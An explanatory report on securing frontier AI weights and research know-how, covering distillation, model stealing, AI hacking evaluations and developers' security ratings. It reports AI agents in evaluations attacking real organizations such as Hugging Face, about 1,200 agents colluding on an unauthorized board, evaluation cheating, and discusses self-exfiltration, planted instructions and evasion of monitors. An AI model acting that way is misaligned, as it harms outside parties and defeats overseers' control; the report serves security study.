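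Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, argues that better algorithms multiply computing power but don't replace it, partly because finding them takes many experiments. The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. A 1.7-fold gain from better algorithms would cut that lead to about 6.5 times. Anthropic has long campaigned for such controls, but Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also concludes that copying methods is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power.

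DeepSeek is a weaker counterexample than it seems. It matched leading American models on several tests with far less computing, but the $5.6 million it reported covered only the final training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

### Copying without a break-in

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed that paying customers could work out part of a commercial language model from its answers. The last layer of such a model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. Because the internal list is much shorter than the list of scores, the scores can vary only in limited ways. By collecting enough scores, the researchers could calculate the length of the internal list and, apart from some mathematical ambiguity, the layer itself.

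"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through their public interface for less than $20. The estimated cost for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo was less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The result showed that a public interface could leak weights, but one layer is far from a working model, and there is no known way to recover the rest of a frontier model with this method.

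Distillation doesn't need the weights at all. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using it on Claude, Anthropic's model, without permission. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
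|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This produces examples that another model can learn to reason from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Resellers supplied many of the accounts, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once, mixing their requests with those of ordinary customers.

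These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and they support its case for tighter export controls. Anthropic says it identified the competitors with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of that.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copiers gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, while about 4 billion were enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would come to about 1.2 billion tokens. That many tokens might improve a particular skill, but it looks like too few to account for a whole model.

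Distillation also works less well with smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5 percent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science. Distilled copies scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters, 49.1 percent with 7 billion and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem solving, the smallest copy scored 83.9 percent, against 97.3 percent for the original. A copy can therefore come close to the original on a narrow skill and remain well behind it overall.

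Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a copier needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The copier still needs to train its model by trial and error on many kinds of tasks. It also depends on the victim selling access to its best model.

Guarding the weights file doesn't prevent distillation. To limit distillation, a developer can check who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns in their requests, as Anthropic says it does, or keep its best models for its own staff. A thief who takes the weights still gains more than a distiller, because a stolen copy has all of the model's abilities and the developer can't cut off access to it.

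### Waiting for others

A company can also wait for rivals to rediscover a method. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other developers produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI also describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

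Waiting for an open-weight model takes even less effort. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the lag on each day by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations on resampled test results. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

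Four months may therefore be too short. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that could be because testers often rent open models from outside companies that may run them less well. Interconnects reports a gap of three to seven months on Epoch AI's index since the release of DeepSeek-R1.

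The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on important tests.

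An open model can catch up with closed models on tests and still not be usable for the same work. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that newer open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

These figures cover only released models. A developer may have a much better model that it hasn't released, so the gap between open models and the best model a thief could steal may be wider than any of these figures. The lag could also grow if more developers stop publishing weights. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have kept up in significant part by distilling American models. If that's right, blocking distillation would lengthen the wait for anyone relying on open models.

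### What theft does to a race

*AI 2027* describes two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the scenario, China is about six months behind when it steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how much AI would speed up research on each side. A figure of 2 means research goes twice as fast as it would without AI.

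| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's figure divided by DeepCent's | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

The theft falls between the first two dates. DeepCent's research goes from 1.5 to 4 times normal speed, but OpenBrain's also speeds up, so the ratio hardly changes. By August the American lead is growing again. In this forecast, a stolen model helps a rival keep pace for a while, but the side with more chips and newer models still comes out ahead.

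The table doesn't show how much of DeepCent's progress comes from the theft, because Dean gives no forecast without it. The result also includes the effect of American cyberattacks, which Dean estimates slow DeepCent's research by 40 percent by December 2027. Nobody has observed research accelerating as much as the scenario describes. *AI 2027* calls its account of 2027 much more speculative than its account of earlier years, and says AI progress that year could plausibly be five times slower or faster. Its six-month gap has held up better so far, since it falls within the range of the lags measured in 2026.

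A stolen model that can do research would overcome one of the main limits on stolen weights, because it could help the thief find new methods. If it doubled the thief's rate of algorithmic progress for six months, the thief would make 12 months of progress in that time and get 1.7 times as much from its chips as it otherwise would, the same gain as from stealing six months of methods. The doubling is an assumption, and a thief with few chips might not achieve it, since research also needs computing for experiments. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

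Timing would matter to the thief as well. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. They must choose between stealing a weaker model early and waiting for a better one that they may no longer be able to reach. The theft leads the White House to get involved in OpenBrain's security and provokes American cyberattacks. Dean reports a November 2024 poll at an AI security workshop in which 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030. The respondents had chosen to attend the workshop, so they may have been more worried than most.

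### Which thefts justify strict protection

The case for the strictest protection is weaker for a model already on sale, because rivals can distill some of its abilities and an open model may match it within four to eight months. If the developer mainly wants to keep its lead, its defenses only have to hold for that long. At the egress limit of 100 kilobytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes 116 days, almost all of a four-month lead or about half of an eight-month one. A compressed copy would take less time, but a sound SL4 system could still preserve much of the model's value without the isolation that SL5 requires.

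The case is much stronger for an unreleased model that does AI research. Nobody outside the company can distill it, and no open model matches it yet. If it speeds up research, the thief also gains more than the months it would otherwise have waited for a comparable model. A state with enough chips to run thousands of copies, the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop, could gain a great deal, though a small group would gain far less. Much of this rests on forecasts, so a developer could wait to adopt the strictest measures until it has evidence that its own models are speeding up its research, provided it has already prepared the buildings and hardware.

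Methods need strict protection mainly from rivals with similar numbers of chips. An American company could lose its lead to a domestic competitor that learned six months of its secrets, but a foreign company with a tenth of its computing power would remain far behind even with the same secrets. That would change if China obtained many more chips, because the 1.7-fold gain from those secrets matters more as the gap in computing power shrinks.

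Dangerous abilities are a separate case, because a terrorist group doesn't need to match the leading developers to do harm. If a closed model can help someone build a biological weapon, strong security keeps that help from such a group only until an open model can provide it. The delay is useful if governments spend it preparing, for example by stockpiling medicines or tightening controls on materials. Developers of open models would also have to withhold models with this ability to keep it out of reach for longer.

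## AI systems as attackers, defenders and ways out

People can use a frontier model to break into computers, including those of AI developers. Developers can use the same model to find weaknesses in their own systems first. They also let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) write code and run experiments inside their networks, so an agent could send secrets out. On balance, AI progress makes know-how harder to protect. Its effect on the security of weights depends largely on whether developers fix their systems before attackers get comparable models.

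### How well models hack

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, completed them 73 percent of the time.

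Each exercise tests one skill, while a real intrusion can take human experts hours, days or weeks. AISI therefore also builds simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

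Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The networks are also small, and the model starts with access to them. According to AISI, they have no active defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off an alarm. Even weak detection would matter over a 32-step attack. If each step had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of alerting someone, an attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time.

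AISI found that models do better when testers give them more computing power, so a test with a tight limit can understate what a well-funded attacker would achieve. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if testers miss it. The upward trend is clearer than any single score. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided has been doubling every few months, and the pace has increased.

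Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company ran with OpenAI on real systems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the successful attacks involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Careful defenses therefore still seem to stop today's models when they work alone, though a skilled team using GPT-6 Astra might do better.

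### From a lone hacker to a team

RAND classifies attacks by the people, time, money and existing access behind them. A strong model mainly adds cheap labor. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its harder exercises, which would cost $250 at half a cent per thousand tokens, RAND's top estimate in 2024. Even if a newer model cost ten times as much, a lone professional with the $10,000 budget RAND assumes could afford four attempts.

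RAND's scores for the 38 routes to the weights give a rough idea of how much AI could help a lone professional attacker. Twenty of the routes run through software flaws, stolen logins, access controls and AI systems. RAND's experts rated 12 of these above the lowest score for a lone professional and 18 for a criminal syndicate. If a model let the professional match the syndicate on all 20, his total across the 38 routes would rise from 15 to 21, still eight fewer than the syndicate's 29. Most of those eight, such as bribery, extortion and reaching machines in person, need people on the ground or leverage over an insider.

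The syndicate could use the model too. One of its biggest disadvantages compared with a leading state is its lack of a large supply of secret software flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. A state gains less per operation because it already has the experts, but it could run more operations at once.

A small group with a strong model may therefore be able to do what a larger group could, at least over a network. A system built to SL3 would withstand a given operation as well as before, but more people could mount one. A developer that chose SL2 because it expected only opportunists would have to reconsider.

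How soon this happens depends on who gets the models. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that these results don't show whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Someone who stole a closed model's weights wouldn't have to wait for open models to catch up, and having the stolen model could make the next one easier to steal.

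### Agents that left their test environments

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, someone broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On July 20, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own agents, which had been taking a cyber evaluation, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, an organization that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

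On July 30, Anthropic disclosed similar behavior. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

These were intrusions into other organizations, not thefts of weights. They showed that agents can attack targets outside a test without anyone asking them to, and that developers' attempts to isolate them can fail. Developers can also be slow to notice such an attack. OpenAI traced this one to its agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

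Later evidence suggests that such behavior extends beyond two companies' mistakes. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI also ran simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

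### The model as a way out

An AI agent working on its developer's own network starts with better access than most intruders get. It might leak weights or research secrets because an attacker had planted instructions in a file it read, because someone had tampered with its training data, or because doing so helped with a task. Safety researchers also worry that a model might copy itself to escape its developer's control. AISI has built tests for some of the abilities this would take, including replication (RepliBench, 2025) and breaking out of a restricted environment (SandboxEscapeBench, 2026). An escaped model would still need chips to run on, as would anyone who stole its weights.

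In these cases the agent resembles an insider, but some defenses against human insiders don't carry over. Requiring two employees to approve a sensitive operation helps because they may have different loyalties and make different mistakes. A developer shouldn't count two copies of one model as two approvers, since both would probably follow the same planted instruction.

A hardware cap on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model is trying to move the weights. It would have done little to protect Hugging Face, however, because attack commands take up very little data. To protect others from its agents, a developer would also have to restrict which outside systems the agents can contact, or cut them off from outside networks altogether.

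### Assistants that cross compartments

Know-how can leak through an AI tool that works as its designers intended. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant may have access to a company's entire codebase, while each employee is allowed to open only part of it. The assistant could then give an employee a method from a compartment she isn't allowed to enter. In their example of the training recipe, a data researcher in SUMMIT might ask for a faster script and get back some of ALPINE's code without her or the company realizing it.

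An intruder who took over an employee's account could ask the AI assistant more deliberate questions than the employee would. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects. Nobody has shown publicly that a frontier developer lost a training method this way, but security staff at frontier companies told RAND they were increasingly concerned.

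A company can restrict an assistant to the files its user may read if the assistant looks up files on request, because the company can check permissions each time. These checks don't work once the company has trained the assistant on the files, since the method may then be in the model's weights, where no permission system applies. RAND's researchers therefore recommend that, at ISL2 and above, a company review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary. At the higher levels, each compartment may need its own assistant, which would have less information about the company's work and so be less useful.

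Agents can also infer information that nobody gave them. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a restricted environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A developer that hides a secret document may still reveal some of its contents through related clues in logs and file names.

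### The encryption warning of December 2026

Many defenses for weights and know-how depend on encryption. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The NSA had announced new measures in October against the threat from quantum computers, according to its *News & Highlights*, but now wanted agencies to move faster. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption, which should resist both ordinary and quantum computers. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't upgrade immediately.

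The NSA and two other US government bodies said in a separate statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies issued a joint statement the same day supporting the US call to upgrade encryption systems (Associated Press, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

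On December 5, OpenAI published a more detailed joint statement with Anthropic. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so ordinary software fixes can't remove them, but they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

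Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the discoveries are, because neither the companies nor the government has said which methods are affected. Some coverage risked confusing the discoveries with a theoretical attack on certain post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published two days before the warning. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

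The recommended remedy is to adopt NIST's new standards, which replace the methods for agreeing on encryption keys and for digital signatures, so the weaknesses are probably in one or both of these methods. Key agreement lets two computers that have never exchanged a secret choose an encryption key by sending messages that anyone can read. It is safe only if an eavesdropper can't solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time.

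### What the warning means for stored secrets

According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A developer that upgrades its encryption in 2027 can't protect messages that a spy recorded in 2026. How much this matters depends on how long the contents stay valuable. If the spy learned to decrypt the recordings in 2029, a training trick that rivals had rediscovered within six months would be worthless, but a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could still be dangerous.

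Know-how is more exposed to recording than weights are, because intelligence services can cheaply store years of a company's chat messages and documents, while a single model may take up terabytes and soon be out of date. A developer that sends weights between data centers should still assume that someone may be recording them.

Confidential computing relies on a chip proving its identity with a signature, and secure systems run only code or firmware with a valid signature. If someone could forge signatures, both checks could fail. A company can replace software more easily than a signing method built into thousands of chips, so developers should ask chipmakers about this risk before ordering.

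RAND's researchers list post-quantum encryption among the measures for ISL4. After the December warning, it makes little sense to wait until ISL4 to adopt it. Companies at ISL2 also send their secrets over networks that others can tap, and their suppliers are already switching to it.

The discovery is also know-how worth guarding. An intelligence service that stole a way to break common encryption could use it on everything it had recorded. The central idea might fit in a short document. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. Guarding the documents alone wouldn't be enough, because a thief with the weights of the model that helped find a weakness might be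 able to find it again.

Secrecy can only delay rivals, because they know from the announcement that there is something to find, and two companies found weaknesses independently. But defenders can make knowledge of the weaknesses much less valuable by changing their encryption, and they have no similar remedy for a stolen training recipe. The companies therefore mainly need to keep the weaknesses secret until most important systems have switched.

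The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument. But each new finding could also be stolen, which would save the thief the time and computing needed to discover it. Companies can more easily justify continuing the research if they can show that they keep such findings secure.

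### Finding flaws first

Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The best evidence is the month the Firefox team spent making repairs with early access to Mythos. OpenAI's tests of Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in operating systems. Astra produced a working attack on a hardened kernel, the core of an operating system, within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws, asked for repairs and withheld the details while systems might still be vulnerable.

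A frontier developer gets its best model before anyone else does, and it can give that model its own source code and system settings, which outsiders have to discover for themselves. If open models take four to seven months to catch up, the developer has about that long to search its systems for weaknesses with a better tool than most attackers have. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which it used frontier models to check its own research platform for wrong settings, a kind of mistake that even an amateur can exploit.

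Faster discovery could also hurt the strongest attackers, who depend on stocks of secret flaws. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study that found an average of 6.9 years between an attacker's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. If flaws came to light at a steady rate, a state would lose about 13 percent of its stock each year. If AI cut the average to one year, the state would lose about 63 percent. The one-year figure is illustrative, and the state could use AI to find replacements.

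Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and every user has to install it, which many are slow to do. The evidence so far measures flaws that defenders found or fixed, and doesn't show that fewer attackers are getting in.

### Monitoring at scale

AI can also read far more than a security team can. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, a person would need nearly 15 working weeks to read them all, while a model could read them as they appeared and alert someone to the few that mattered.

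The monitoring software that RAND recommends at ISL3 flags departures from each user's normal behavior. An AI model could also judge the content of what users write and copy. A model reading the notes into which Linwei Ding copied Google's files might have noticed thousands of pages about chip design accumulating.

The evidence that this works is thinner than for finding flaws. In December 2025, AISI published tests of whether sabotage by AI coding agents could get past monitoring systems. In July 2026, it described early lessons and unsolved problems from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. These tests help developers find blind spots, but they are only indirect evidence about people stealing secrets. OpenAI's week-long delay also suggests that, at least in July, its monitoring of its own agents was inadequate.

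A monitor that reads every compartment creates a risk of its own, because an intruder who controlled it could learn more than one who had taken over any single team. A developer could instead run a separate monitor in each compartment, but then no single monitor would detect someone collecting a small piece of information from each.

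## How well the developers are protected today

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. If that is right, the two companies can keep out most criminals but probably not a leading state. Anthropic has said much the same about itself. Outsiders know less about the other developers. They also can't easily tell whether anyone has already stolen a closed model.

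### The December ratings

The newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and according to Daily Sabah, neither company immediately answered the agency's request for comment.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to *Financial Times*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney. She may have drawn on the same assessments as the unnamed sources, in which case her statement is not independent evidence.

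Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The company also said that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, but that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, the Greek news site Protothema reports. In these reported replies, neither company claimed it could keep out a leading state.

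Anthropic's objection is fair. Someone outside a company can't count the people who can copy the weights, or check whether a cap on outgoing data covers every connection. But an outside assessor could err in either direction, by overlooking a good defense or by giving a company credit for one that doesn't work in practice. An assessor with full access could settle most of these points. On the day of the report, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan called for independent evaluators to get such access, though he was talking about models' abilities and safety measures in general.

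Some retellings changed the rating. The summary above Mehta's article places both companies "below the required Rand Corporation Level 3 standard", while the article itself has "at or below". A company just below SL3 may lack only a few of the measures on RAND's list, but "below" could also mean SL1. "Required" is also wrong, because RAND's levels are guidelines.

### What Anthropic's security leaves out

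The most useful public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, summarizes its appendix on protecting weights. Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to stop cybercriminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists, who break into computers for political reasons. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop these attackers.

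SL3 covers insiders, so whether Anthropic meets it depends partly on whom the company counts as "sophisticated". If the term includes a senior researcher who already works with the weights, Anthropic falls short of SL3 by its own account, and Rosen's "not even fully" is the more accurate description. Companies rarely have a reason to understate their security, so this admission deserves more weight than the unnamed sources. But Anthropic wants government help against foreign states, which gives it some reason to emphasize what it can't do alone.

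The table compares the ten controls in Anthropic's appendix with the seven measures that RAND (2024) urged developers to adopt first in its study of model weights. None of the seven was in wide use at the time, and RAND thought all of them feasible within a year. The matches between Anthropic's controls and RAND's priorities are approximate.

| RAND's priority in 2024 | Related controls on Anthropic's 2026 list |
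|---|---|
| Keep all copies on a few controlled and monitored systems | Restrictions on cloud storage locations; central monitoring that flags unusual activity |
| Let fewer people reach the weights | Approval by two people; hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts |
| Make it harder to take weights out through the programs that use them | Caps on outgoing data; refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations |
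| Build several layers of defense | Separate network segments; lists of approved software; physical login keys; approval of individual devices |
| Hire outsiders to attack the system | None |
| Run an insider threat program | None by that name, though two-person approval helps |
| Adopt confidential computing | None |

Anthropic may have chosen which ten controls to list, so an empty row is a reason to ask about a measure but doesn't prove that the company lacks it.

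The list also does not show how well the controls work. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but removed the caveats from the public version and did not say which six they applied to. This is a reasonable choice, since publishing its own weak points would be foolish, but readers learn little more than that a control exists. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 standard, it predicted that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

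The company also expects the job to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and each new site is another place to attack. It expects models to improve attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond. The more it does to stop people from copying Claude through ordinary accounts, the more attractive stealing the weights becomes. This probably matters most for states, because a company that can open thousands of fake accounts may still not know how to break into a guarded data center.

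### Protection against copying through the front door

Anthropic's defenses against distillation are newer, and the company describes them as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and then trains a model that does measurably better at coding, hacking or biology.

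Anthropic's defenses withhold the most instructive parts of Claude's output. Customers see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Claude also writes short passages between tool calls, explaining what it found and what it will try next, and a smaller model now replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. To test the defenses, Anthropic trained base models, which had not yet been taught to act as assistants, on transcripts from its own service. The defenses clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. At the time of the August report, the defenses applied only to Claude Fable 5, and a bug had weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after the model's release.

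These results are unusually specific for a company to publish about its own defenses. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and a rival could try training methods that Anthropic didn't.

### What is known about other developers

OpenAI has made fewer public claims about which attackers it can stop, but its staff have described some of its methods. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing sources at the company, that OpenAI had tightened its security after mid-2024 and sped up the work when DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. Babel's Ukrainian summary of the article describes a policy called information tenting, which restricts who may know about a project. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1 under the codename Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices.

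The company kept much of its technology on systems with no internet connection, used fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked any internet connection that had not been specifically approved. It had also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly security chief at the software company Palantir, as its own security chief, and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board to oversee cybersecurity.

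Tenting resembles the formal compartments RAND recommends at ISL3, but a habit of asking colleagues is weaker than a login system that enforces the list. Blocking connections by default limits where data can go but not how much can go through an approved connection, so it can't replace an egress limit. The same report raised a concern about growing xenophobia in American technology companies, many of whose skilled employees are of Asian descent. All of this describes the company as it was in 2025, and the information came from its own staff.

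Google DeepMind's framework describes a level of protection, "Security Level 2+", in more detail than most frameworks do. But it describes what the company intends to do, and doesn't show that every system holding a top model already complies.

The December report gave no rating for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Anthropic's claim that no frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders and well-equipped states implicitly includes them, but Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts frontier AI companies as a group at roughly SL3, but a single figure doesn't show the differences between companies.

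A company without a rating could be better or worse protected than the two that have one. Developers that publish most of their weights, as several Chinese companies do, have less to guard, but attackers could still have reason to steal their unreleased models and training methods.

### Weights

Both well-known leaks of weights began with copies that the developer had given to others. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, a strong model of unknown origin appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

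A better-guarded data center would not have prevented either leak, because the files were already on other people's computers, where the developers' monitoring and limits on outgoing data didn't apply.

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outside attacker broke in and took the weights of a closed frontier model. The Mistral leak comes closest, since the company had not published that model, but the copy came from a customer, and the model was no longer Mistral's newest. As newmoney stresses, the December ratings judge how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether one has succeeded.

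### Conversations, documents and access

Research know-how has leaked in ways that took less effort. Linwei Ding copied Google's files on AI chips and supercomputers while he worked there. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology.

The New York Times made the OpenAI intrusion public in July 2024. It reported that the hacker had read employees' discussions in an online forum but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but decided not to announce the intrusion publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

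That reasoning makes sense for a company that worries mainly about its customers' data, but less so for research secrets. A discussion among researchers about why a method works can be worth more to a rival than a customer list, and a hacker working for a state could easily pass for a private individual.

In April 2026, some outside contractors gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release generally. They worked for companies that label training data for Anthropic, and they used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used the key to reach Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview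 for about two of them.

attacksurfaceai describes what seems to be the same incident, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its early-access program for selected partners. If so, people whom Anthropic hadn't chosen were using the model almost as soon as its chosen partners were.

Anthropic learned of the problem through an outside tip, shut off the access within 90 minutes and closed the flaw the same day. It says that nobody took weights or customer data or got into its main networks. The company could end the contractors' use of the model by disabling a key, which would not have worked if they had stolen the weights. But it couldn't take back anything they had already learned, such as flaws in other people's software.

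According to rud.is, roughly 50,000 contractors at outside companies gave feedback on Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026, and only their own employers had vetted them. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits the number of people who can copy the weights to 20, but a developer that stays within this limit may still depend on the honesty of thousands of others who can reach its models or the systems around them.

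### How losses come to light

The known losses are poor evidence about the unknown ones, because in each case something drew attention to the loss.

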